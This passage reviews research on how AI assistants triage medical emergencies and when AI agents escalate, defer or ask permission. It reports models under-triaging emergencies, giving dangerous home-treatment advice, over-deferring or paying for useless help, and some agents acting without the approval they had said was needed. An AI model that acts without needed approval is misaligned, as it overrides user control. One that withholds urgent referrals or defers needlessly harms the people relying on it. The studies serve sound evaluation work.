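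About 60% of all free-text answers were conditional plans like this one, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. A conditional plan resembles the clarifying question in the threshold model, except that the patient must do the test and act on the result alone. That is riskier than asking and waiting for a reply, because a frightened or confused patient may misread the meter or decide the number is close enough. The ketoacidosis answer reduces the risk by telling anyone who can't check to go to the emergency department.

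When the models had to choose a letter, all their misses came from one vignette, the asthma attack described by symptoms alone. They recommended the emergency department for that patient in 4 of 12 runs with the original message and 2 of 12 with the rewritten one.

These may not have been mistakes. A doctor on Fraile Navarro and colleagues' team did not consider the emergency department the only defensible answer for someone who could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases that ChatGPT Health under-triaged. The two teams may disagree only about the cost ratio, which affects the reference answer to any borderline vignette.

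### What the two papers establish

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that in January 2026, a publicly available product repeatedly told a patient with worsening asthma to wait a day or two, and sometimes told a patient with ketoacidosis to do the same. This advice could have hurt someone who followed it. The study can't show how often the product failed in ordinary conversations, or how it would have handled most other emergencies.

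Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that a miss rate from this kind of test depends heavily on the format. They can't show that ChatGPT Health was safer than it seemed, because they tested six other models, some of which were probably more capable than the one behind ChatGPT Health. The models also gave new answers in each format, so they can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

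The comparison is closer when limited to the variants that both teams ran. On those, ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer for 80.0% of the 60 vignettes, compared with 81.8% for the other models with the same prompt. It missed one of the four emergencies, but four cases are too few to show whether it was better or worse than the others at recognising emergencies.

Answer format doesn't always have the same effect. In a separate experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the letter-choice runs and all 25 of the free-text runs, while two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation largely restores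 the models' performance. The researchers withdrew that general claim after the larger test found that free text made the results slightly worse.

They also told models to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon someone needs to see the patient. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant was right on 90.0% of the vignettes, the highest score in the paper. That score comes from a single run, but the distinction is useful for referral because a less serious condition can be more urgent. For example, a twisted testicle is less serious than cancer but can't wait until next week.

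Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is a conversation with scripted patient replies, in which the model can ask about the glucose reading and get an answer before the researchers score its advice.

### Tests from later in 2026

In several newer studies, models answered freely and specialists judged the replies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 vignettes in Chinese, three times each, in August 2026. Half described emergencies, and some included misleading details, such as a relative's mistaken reassurance.

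Four of the models, including ChatGPT running GPT-5.6 Sol, recommended emergency care in all 75 of their responses to emergencies. Kimi failed to do so once, and Claude Opus 4.8 failed five times. Each model also recommended emergency care in between zero and three of its 75 responses to cases that weren't emergencies. The models had more trouble deciding whether someone without an emergency needed an appointment or could stay at home.

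ChatGPT made three needless emergency referrals and missed no emergencies, while Claude missed five emergencies and made no needless referrals. On these counts, ChatGPT did better unless a missed emergency is less than 0.6 times as bad as a needless referral, which nobody is likely to believe. Cai and colleagues point out that a model that sent everyone to the emergency department would also have missed no emergencies, but would have been right on only half of the cases.

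In one case that Claude missed, a 58-year-old with diabetes had numbness and swelling around the genitals and a low fever. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue and can kill quickly. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetes and suggested a clinic visit "today or tomorrow", with emergency care only if the fever rose, the swelling spread or the pain became severe. This plan was also conditional, but it delayed emergency care until the patient got worse, even though the risk was already high enough to justify it.

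A reply can correctly refer a patient to emergency care and still include dangerous advice. Kimi and DeepSeek both recommended emergency care for a patient whose trapped foreskin was cutting off the blood supply, but they also gave detailed instructions for fixing the problem at home. The urologists judged the instructions dangerous because repeated attempts could delay treatment. Both replies would have received full scores on a vignette test that scored only the level of urgency.

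Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, on 20 invented calls from cancer patients. All three recommended urgent assessment in all 12 urgent cases. They over-triaged 15% to 20% of the calls and under-triaged 5% to 10%. In each under-triaged case, the tool failed to recommend follow-up within 24 hours for a milder problem.

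These vignettes may have been fairly easy. A trainee doctor wrote them from the same checklist that defined the right answers, so the danger signs were probably clear. The prompt also asked how to advise "the patient" and whether they could stay at home, as a clinician might, whereas a patient might not know which symptoms to mention. Because 12 of the 20 cases were urgent, a tool that called every case urgent would have been right 60% of the time, not far below the 70% to 80% that the three tools scored.

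### Respiratory questions and late-life depression

Two other studies from later in 2026 had less reassuring results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in July 2026 on 150 questions about lung and breathing problems. Two-thirds of the questions were adapted from ones that patients had posted publicly, and 50 of the 150 needed an immediate emergency response. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of those 50, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Across all 150 questions, each chatbot over-triaged between 5% and 7%.

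However, the published figures are inconsistent. An answer to one of the 50 emergencies can't be too urgent, so each must be acceptable, under-triaged or without a clear recommendation. For ChatGPT, 42 were acceptable and four were under-triaged, which leaves four without a clear recommendation. But the paper reports only two such answers from ChatGPT across all 150 questions. The figures for Gemini and Grok have the same problem.

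Xiao, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), using 90 questions from older people and their families. Thirty were high-risk cases, such as an older person making plans to die or refusing food. ChatGPT treated 16.7% of these cases as less urgent than they were, Gemini 26.7%, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, 36.7%.

This study also scored how complete each crisis response was, using five components. A reply could correctly recommend emergency help and still leave out what the family should do until it arrived. ChatGPT included all five components in 40.0% of its replies to high-risk cases, Gemini in 26.7%, and Doubao in 13.3%. The replies most often left out advice not to leave the person alone, to involve someone they trust, and to put medicines and other dangerous items out of reach.

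The gap was clearest when a family member was asking. In 14 such high-risk cases, ChatGPT recommended emergency or crisis help in 13 but advised constant supervision in only 11. Doubao recommended emergency or crisis help in 10 and advised constant supervision in 6. Whether the assistant advises supervision is a more useful measure than whether a banner appeared, since it covers the time when the family has no outside help.

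The depression study shares five of its six authors with the respiratory study. Both papers report 5, 9 and 15 major safety errors for their three chatbots, and both report 14 under-triaged answers from Gemini and 20 from the third chatbot, even though the questions, the number of questions and the third chatbot differed. The matches could be a coincidence, but the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence, and another team needs to confirm their exact percentages.

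### How many emergencies a test needs

The miss rates in these tests range from zero to more than half.

| Test | Different emergencies | Share under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, main test | 4 vignettes, 2 conditions | 51.6% |
| ChatGPT Health, textbook cases | 8 vignettes, 4 conditions | 0% |
| Urology, six models | 25 | 0% to 6.7% |
| Cancer telephone triage, three tools | 12 | 0% |
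| Respiratory questions, three chatbots | 50 | 8% to 22% |
| Late-life depression, three chatbots | 30 | 16.7% to 36.7% |

The later tests in the table used newer models, but also different cases, scales and standards, so the table shouldn't be read as a record of progress since January. For example, the urologists had only one category for people who needed a doctor but not an emergency department, while the respiratory study had three.

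Most of the tests are also too small to show that an assistant is safe. If an assistant misses a share m of all emergencies, the chance that it misses none of the n unrelated emergencies in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. With the 12 emergencies in the cancer calls, this chance is still 5% when m is about 22%. A perfect score on those calls is thus compatible, at the usual standard of evidence, with missing about one emergency in five. A perfect score on the 25 urological emergencies is compatible with missing 11%.

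To show a miss rate below 5%, the limit for American trauma systems, a test would need about 59 different emergencies with no misses. To show a rate below 1%, it would need about 300. Repeating the same cases doesn't help much with this, but it does show whether an assistant gives the same advice each time. In the urology study, Claude's three answers put the patient in the same category for only 78% of vignettes, so whether a patient got the right advice sometimes depended on chance.

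Even 300 vignettes would give a useful miss rate only for emergencies like the ones in the test. If the researchers wrote mostly about strokes and allergic reactions, an assistant could get a perfect score and still miss asthma attacks.

### How HealthBench grades a referral

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is much larger. According to TechRound, it contains 5,000 realistic conversations, written with the help of 262 doctors from 60 countries. Emergency referral is one of its main themes. The model writes the next reply in the conversation instead of choosing a level of urgency, and a second model, GPT-4.1, grades the reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that case. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, and the total becomes a score between 0 and 1.

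This solves some of the problems with a four-level scale. Doctors can reward a conditional plan if it suits the case and penalise dangerous instructions even when the referral is correct. According to The Decoder, the criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and how well the reply follows instructions.

The drawback is that points for one criterion can make up for failing another. Suppose, with invented criteria, that a reply to someone with chest pain can earn 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining the likely causes and 4 for clear language. A reply that meets every criterion except the ambulance gets 10 of the 20 points, or 0.5. A reply that says only "Call an ambulance now" might get 14 points, or 0.7. The second reply is clearly better for the patient, but the gap between the scores hardly reflects the risk of leaving out the ambulance.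 Once the benchmark averages thousands of conversations, a model can raise its score by explaining things better while missing just as many emergencies.

Its successor, HealthBench Professional, tests work that clinicians do, so it is less like a worried person asking for help at home. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's) gives scores out of 100 from April 2026. GPT-5.4 got 59.0 in OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for clinicians and 48.1 without it, Claude Opus 4.7 got 47.0, and doctors with unlimited time and internet access got 43.7. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 0.660, or 66.0 on the same scale, according to *HealthBench Professional* (LLM Stats). The test deliberately over-represents difficult conversations, so a score of 66 doesn't mean that a third of the answers to ordinary questions are bad. The score also doesn't show how often a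 model misses an emergency.

In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors compared replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model for free users, with replies from older models and from other doctors. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed a warning sign or a needed referral less often than the older models or the other doctors did. This is encouraging because the comparison looks separately at the error that matters most. But a ranking doesn't show how many emergencies the model still misses, and OpenAI ran the comparison itself.

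### Writing cases outside medicine

These tests are all about health, where guidelines and specialists can provide a reference answer. The same method could be used for other questions where a mistake can do serious harm, but the right answer would sometimes depend on different factors.

A gas leak is the simplest case because the safe advice for almost everyone is the same, which is to leave and call from outside. A test could check whether the assistant gives that advice before it discusses the boiler. A legal deadline is harder to test. If a tenant asks how to word a reply to an eviction notice, the assistant may write an excellent letter without finding out that the reply is due tomorrow. The test case would have to leave out the date, and scorers would have to give the assistant credit for asking about it.

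Giving a helpline number to someone experiencing domestic violence can endanger them if their partner reads their messages, so a test that gave a point for every number would reward some harmful answers. The people who write the reference answers would need to know how domestic violence develops, as the doctors did for asthma, and they might disagree as much as the doctors did.

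## Experiments that change the costs or the stakes

A vignette test can show that an assistant missed an emergency without showing why. The assistant may have judged an emergency unlikely, or it may have recognised the danger but applied too high a threshold for sending anyone to hospital. The first problem calls for better medical knowledge, while the second may only need a lower threshold. To tell them apart, researchers keep the cases the same and change the stated cost of a mistake. They can also change what is at stake in a task, without mentioning costs, and see whether the assistant behaves differently.

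### Recovering a model's cost ratio

Yamin and colleagues reused the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. For each case, they asked a model two questions in separate conversations. In one, they asked how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care now, without mentioning costs. In the other, they asked for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning (the working a model does before it replies).

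A cost ratio can be inferred from the two sets of answers together. Suppose a model refers nearly every patient it gives more than a 20% chance of having an emergency, and almost nobody below that. Under the triage formula, 20% is the right threshold if a missed emergency is four times as bad as a needless trip, so the model acts as though the ratio is 4. Real decisions don't switch at exactly one point, so the researchers fitted a curve to them and took the threshold from it. In most configurations, applying this single threshold to the model's own probabilities matched 80% to 100% of its decisions.

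When the prompt stated no costs, the recovered ratios all favoured safety, some moderately and others strongly. They varied with both the model and the level of reasoning, so a company that lowers the reasoning level to save money could unintentionally change how many of its users go to hospital.

A recovered ratio describes how a model acts on its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a model estimates a 5% chance of an emergency for patients whose real chance is 30%. If it refers everyone whose estimate is above 10%, the implied ratio is 9, which sounds cautious, but all of those patients would still be left at home.

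### Stating the costs of triage

Yamin and colleagues also measured each model's discrimination, using a standard score called the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that the model ranked every emergency above every non-emergency.

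A model with a perfect AUROC can still miss every emergency. If it gives each emergency a 40% chance of being one and each other case a 10% chance, it ranks every emergency above every other case, but a policy of referring only cases above 50% would send nobody to hospital. A threshold of 20% would catch every emergency with no false alarms.

The four models in the main comparison, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powers ChatGPT Health, ranked patients well on the main set of cases, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The other three models caught 94% to 100% by default, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Even a model that caught only 94% and had a 28% false-alarm rate would do less harm on these cases than ChatGPT Health if a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as a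 needless trip.

The researchers then added costs to the decision prompt, using seven ratios from 1:100 (an unnecessary visit is 100 times as bad as a missed emergency) to 100:1. For example, they might assign a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, and ask for the decision with the lowest expected cost.

Most of the capable models roughly followed the prompt. GPT and DeepSeek models that used reasoning followed the stated ratio closely across most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. The two Claude models always adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted when reasoning was off or minimal. Giving the models a threshold ("at least 0.09") instead of a ratio produced similar results.

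When the prompt included a ratio of 5 or 10, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering a threshold normally increases needless referrals too, so this result suggests that a high threshold wasn't the only problem. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. At the same rate of needless referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. Stating the ratio may have made GPT-5-mini's decisions more consistent as well as more cautious.

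The study's weakest point is its small number of emergencies. Only 64 of the 576 cases in the main set are emergencies, and all 64 are variants of the four vignettes about asthma and ketoacidosis. The AUROC of 0.99 on them is therefore little evidence of how well the method would detect strokes or poisonings. A larger set of 1,248 cases gave AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94, but in most of the cases labelled emergencies, the doctors would have accepted an appointment within 24–48 hours.

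The researchers also could not rerun ChatGPT Health, because the version in the original test is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't published its instructions. GPT-5-mini is a reasonable substitute because its decisions resembled the product's more than any other model's did. But GPT-5-mini answered a yes-or-no question, while ChatGPT Health had to choose among four levels of urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the format alone can greatly change the miss rate on these vignettes.

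The prompt also told the models that they had training in decision analysis. The results show that capable models can apply a numerical cost when asked to calculate, but not how they would respond if a clinic wrote "err on the side of caution".

### When deferring is a third option

In the triage study, a model could only refer the patient or not. An earlier experiment by Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The models could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

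This experiment adds the cost of deferring to the calculation. If missing an illness costs 10, a false diagnosis costs 1 and deferring costs 0.5, the model should rule out the illness when its probability is below 5%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. If deferring costs only 0.01, the range for deferring widens to between 0.1% and 99%. In some tasks, several models deferred on almost every case, as if a clinician's time cost almost nothing.

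Adding a probability to the prompt made the models more decisive, even when the probability was the model's own estimate from another conversation. The patient's risk was the same, which suggests that the models had deferred partly because of how the prompt presented the uncertainty.

Asking the models about their priorities didn't work well. The ratios they reported matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, depending on the model and on whether the question included a specific case, while the ratios inferred from their behaviour matched 61% to 82%. An organisation that wants to know how an assistant weighs errors should therefore test its decisions instead of asking it.

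Stating the costs usually moved these models in the right direction, but less reliably than in the triage study. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. The triage study used newer models, which may partly explain why it found better control.

### Escalation thresholds in eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju applied a similar idea to agents that can pass a decision back to a supervisor. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone would prefer. In each case, the researchers knew what the people had decided.

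The model read a case and a hint about how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases. For a loan, the hint might say that 91% of applications with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made a prediction, and in the next turn it chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. Because the hints covered a range of accuracies, the researchers could estimate each model's "implicit threshold", the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

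The table converts each threshold into a cost ratio using the escalation formula. A threshold of 81%, for example, is right for an agent whose mistakes cost about five times as much as an interruption.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake, in interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
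| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

If a threshold is above 100%, the fitted line implies that the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. No cost ratio can justify that if the supervisor's time has any value.

A model's size and maker did not predict its threshold well. GPT-5-nano is much more cautious than the larger GPT-5-mini, while the smaller Qwen model is less cautious than the larger one. A company that switched between models from the same developer could send its staff far more or far fewer escalations without changing its instructions.

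The researchers also removed the hint to see what level of accuracy the models' behaviour implied. In 66% of the combinations of model and type of case, the models acted as though they were more accurate than they were. On average, GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its implied accuracy was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 too high on toxic comments.

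### Prompting and training an agent to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the correct threshold for acting. They counted how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Addition to the basic set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
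| Stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both reasoning and a stated cost to improve. Reasoning alone made its predictions better, but it also escalated less, which cancelled out the benefit. It made little use of the cost when it was given that without reasoning. GPT-5-mini improved with either addition, perhaps because its reasoning can't be switched off entirely.

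Training worked better than prompting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation. The model learned to read the accuracy from the hint, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. With a ratio of 4, an accuracy of 91% gives 0.36, so the agent should act, while an accuracy of 70% gives 1.2, so it should escalate. After training, the model was right 100% of the time in nearly every test, including on the film task, which it hadn't seen in training.

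But without the hint, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%, because the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in the formula.

Even the 84% figure overstates how well the model decides when to escalate. The threshold is 50% at a ratio of 2 and 98% at a ratio of 50, so any guess in that range about its own accuracy leads the agent to act in the first case and escalate in the second. The exact guess matters at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, and there the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it to calculate when to escalate but not to judge its own accuracy, and an agent in real use rarely gets a reliable hint about that.

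Another kind of training gives the model no hint and penalises wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a logic puzzle on which this cut a model's wrong answers from 48.4% to 7.8%, while its "I don't know" answers rose from none to 70.3%. Its correct answers must have fallen from about 52% to 22%. If "I don't know" counts as neutral, this change is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about three-quarters as much harm as a right answer does good. On another puzzle there was no such trade-off, as wrong answers fell from 93.8% to 9.4% and accuracy rose to 42.2%.

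### Paying for help that can't pay off

Chatbots in the vignette tests sometimes failed to refer people to a human. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* documents the opposite mistake, in which models ask for help that is certain to lower their score.

Seven open-weight models each received 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could answer by itself or consult an expert whose accuracy the prompt gave as 60%, 80% or 95%. A correct answer earned 1 point whoever supplied it, and a wrong one earned nothing. Consulting incurred a fixed fee and a waiting cost, even if the expert was wrong. The experiment used 54 combinations of accuracy and costs.

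Under the earlier rule for a fallible human, the model should consult the expert only if the expert's advantage in accuracy is larger than the total cost. At the highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, the model should never consult, whatever its own accuracy, because consulting leaves it with −0.5 points at best and answering alone leaves it with zero at worst. The seven models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

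All seven models consulted the expert more often on questions where a separate test showed they had less confidence. They adjusted much less to the expert's accuracy and the penalty for waiting. When help was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultations by at least 42 percentage points in every model, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6. Introducing a small penalty of 0.1 points for waiting should have reduced consultations, but in four models it increased them by 12 to 14 percentage points.

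One possible explanation is that mentioning the expert makes a model more likely to choose the expert, regardless of the details given. In a version where waiting carried no penalty, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds increased consultations in five of the seven models, by up to 23 points.

The models made most of their errors in converting the accuracies and cost into expected scores. When asked which of two numbers was larger, they were right at least 98.5% of the time. When given the two accuracies and the cost, they chose the better option only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, where always choosing the same option would score 50%. When given both expected scores, they chose the better option 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

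The study's main weakness is that the models couldn't work through the subtraction before answering, because the researchers turned reasoning off and read each decision from the first symbol of the reply. The seven models were also fairly small, and the researchers had excluded any that almost always or almost never asked for free help. A broader survey of 46 models, including some from OpenAI's GPT-6 series, suggests that the problem isn't limited to those seven. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of the 46 clearly consulted the expert on more than 5% of questions, and 16 did so on more than half. The other 18 showed no clear sign of the problem.

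### Stakes that nobody states

People rarely give an assistant a cost ratio. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder expects it to notice that one of the files is a thesis. Pochampally tested whether models notice such stakes, using 48 matched pairs of short scenarios. The scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one feature, such as how serious a mistake would be or whether the user can undo the action. Ten models judged a proposed action in each scenario five times, choosing whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

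Raising the stakes cut the rate of acting by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model, and making the action irreversible cut it by 17 to 63 points. Whether the user had asked for the action had a much larger effect. For example, an agent might propose moving a meeting to 3 p.m. when the user had asked for that change, or when the user had only asked it to review the calendar for conflicts. When the action went beyond the request, the rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 points.

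Earlier scenarios that pair risky-sounding words with harmless or harmful outcomes give some evidence that the models respond to consequences and not just to wording. In the file-deletion scenarios, putting something important at risk reduced how often the models acted by an average of 28 points, while the wording changed it by only 2. Consequences mattered at least as much as wording in all six groups of scenarios, though in the group about sending emails neither had much effect.

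The effects of stakes and reversibility are uncertain because Pochampally's review of all 24 pairs found that 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. With only the clean pairs, the effect of stakes fell from 42 to 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but rose from 47 to 76 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. Given such large corrections, the clean pairs are too few to rank the models with much confidence.

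The stakes in many of the "low-stakes" scenarios may also have been too high. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and a majority would have let the agent act in only 10% of the low-stakes versions. A model that asked permission in both versions of a pair would show no effect of stakes, but the students would mostly have agreed with it. This may partly explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed zero change in its rate of acting when the stakes rose, even though its decisions agreed with the students' more often than any other model's.

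Agreement with people is a weak test for the same reason. Pochampally wrote a rule that only looked for certain words and phrases, such as those that suggest risk. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. A developer who measured only agreement could pick a system that treats the thesis and a temporary file alike.

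A side test in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study offers limited evidence on whether models respond to unstated stakes. Six of the study's models had to predict whom people would want a driverless car to save in a crash. They escalated 68% to 98% of these cases, and the hint about accuracy made little difference. They may have escalated because lives were at stake, or because they treat moral dilemmas as a topic to hand over. Every dilemma involved deaths, so the test can't distinguish a consequence trigger from a topic trigger.

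### Judging an action and taking it

In the tests so far, Pochampally's models only judged an action described in the prompt. In a further test, the models carried out 48 of the 96 paired scenarios as tasks with simulated tools, and they could stop at any point to ask the user a question. All ten models asked less often than they had when judging the same 48 scenarios.

The table shows six of the models. The first two columns show how often each model asked permission when judging and how often it stopped to ask when working. The next two cover the 29 scenarios where the text gave every detail the relevant tool needed, and show how often the model approved the action and how often it used the tool.

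| Model | Asked, judging | Asked, working | Approved the action | Used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% | 45.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% | 61.4% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% | 64.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% | 64.8% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% | 72.4% | 64.8% |

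The two Gemini models mostly went ahead where they had said they would ask. Claude Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models also asked less, but they used the tool slightly less often than they had approved the action, and they could also end a task by explaining something or refusing. The fall in questions is therefore worrying for the Gemini models but not obviously a problem for the other three.

Pochampally can't say what caused the fall, because several things changed at once. The judging prompt showed a specific action and asked whether the user had authorised it. In the working version, the model had to come up with the action itself, and nothing mentioned permission. Just reading the word "permission" may make a model more careful. Format can also matter, since equivalent versions of the judging question changed how often a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 points.

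The models did much better with written rules. One rule let an agent reschedule a meeting if everyone attending was an employee and the slot wasn't protected. Three of the models applied rules like this with 97% to 100% accuracy and never took an action that a rule reserved for the user. In a separate test with 268 attempts, no model carried out an action after the user had said no. The models' difficulty seems to be noticing that an action needs approval when nobody has said so.

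### Why stated costs work only sometimes

The triage study found that capable models follow a stated cost, while the expert study found models paying for worthless help. Other experiments support the second, more pessimistic result. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost from 0.1 to 100 points, and declining to answer earned zero. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered nearly every question, even on an exam so hard that most of them got the great majority wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

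Whether the models reasoned explains part of the disagreement. Stated costs had little effect on the smallest models in the triage study when they didn't reason, and Qwen3.5-9B needed reasoning to benefit from them. The models in the expert study weren't allowed to reason. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues included models that reason, and those hardly reacted to the penalty either.

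Combining two tasks in one reply may be another cause. In the triage and escalation studies, the decision to defer was a separate question, but in the expert study a model had to solve the problem and decide whether to hand it over in the same reply. Adding a table of expected scores to the prompt in that study made the model's own answers worse by up to 36 percentage points. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes earlier work in which models made better choices about risk when asked for the decision alone or in separate steps. It may therefore help to ask a model for its answer first, and then ask whether to act on it.

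The subject of the task could also affect the results. A model's training text includes a lot about why doctors tolerate false alarms, and much less about why points in a quiz should matter to a model. None of these experiments directly tests whether the subject makes a difference.

In Moon's experiments, a group of small open models declined to answer 20% of questions at a stated confidence target of 75%. When the prompt added that they could reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were reacting to the explicit option to abstain, not to the target. A test of deferral should therefore use several costs, because a high rate of deferral at one cost could come from a model that ignores costs.

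### Inside the model or outside it

If a model can't reliably compare probabilities with costs, ordinary software can do it. The model gives an answer and a probability, and a line of code applies the threshold.

Several studies found that using an external rule to decide when to defer beats leaving the choice to the model. In a second experiment in the expert study, eight models could pass trivia questions to a larger model. The researchers kept all the answers the same and changed only whether the model or the rule decided which answer to use. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models did. It worked just as well with one overall accuracy figure for each model as with a separate confidence for each question, so the gain came from handling the costs correctly, not from knowing which questions were hard.

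Wang and colleagues also applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On the difficult exam, this raised the scores of all ten models when penalties were high, but every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The models were so overconfident that too many of their wrong answers still met the threshold.

The confidence scores can be corrected using questions with known answers, as in the suggestion that a hospital tune its cut-off on reviewed cases. But the correction may not carry over to new material. When Moon applied a correction from one set of trivia questions to another, the external rule did worse at a 75% target than giving the models the option to say "I abstain".

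Training puts the rule inside the model, which suits an assistant that has to handle any request but makes the rule harder to inspect. In the expert study, fine-tuning cut the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87% but made the models less consistent. The researchers presented groups of three offers of equal value that combined the expert's accuracy, the fee and the waiting cost differently. The models treated the three offers differently in 5% to 10% of groups before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards. An external rule would treat equally valuable offers identically, and someone who disagreed with its cost ratio could change a single number.

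The case for an external rule is strong when the tool is narrow. A hospital's triage system makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so the hospital can use one ratio for all of them and revise it when the emergency department is overwhelmed.

A general assistant has no such ratio to look up. It receives questions about the homeowner's wall, a choice of font and ibuprofen through the same text box, and code can't apply the right ratio until something has recognised that a mistake about the wall could bring down a ceiling. Only the model can do that, and the matched pairs suggest that models do it unevenly. A sensible compromise would be for the model to estimate the chance of a mistake and name the kind of harm that could follow, such as wasted time, lost data or injury, and for software to apply a fixed ratio for each kind. The studies support parts of this arrangement, since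 models follow explicit rules well and external thresholds handle costs better than most models do, but none of them tested all of it.

Irreversible actions by agents are easier to handle, because the software can often identify them. It can let an agent move files to the Trash freely but require the user's approval before the agent empties it. This check shouldn't depend on the model's judgment, because some models asked much less often once they were working. It also interrupts the user only for the step that can't be undone, which should help limit approval fatigue.

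## Studies with real users and patients

A written test ends with the assistant's reply, but in real use the user also has to tell the assistant enough for it to detect the danger, and then act on its recommendation. Many people now ask chatbots about their health. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, which comes to about 13% of all adults.

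### A trial with 1,298 people

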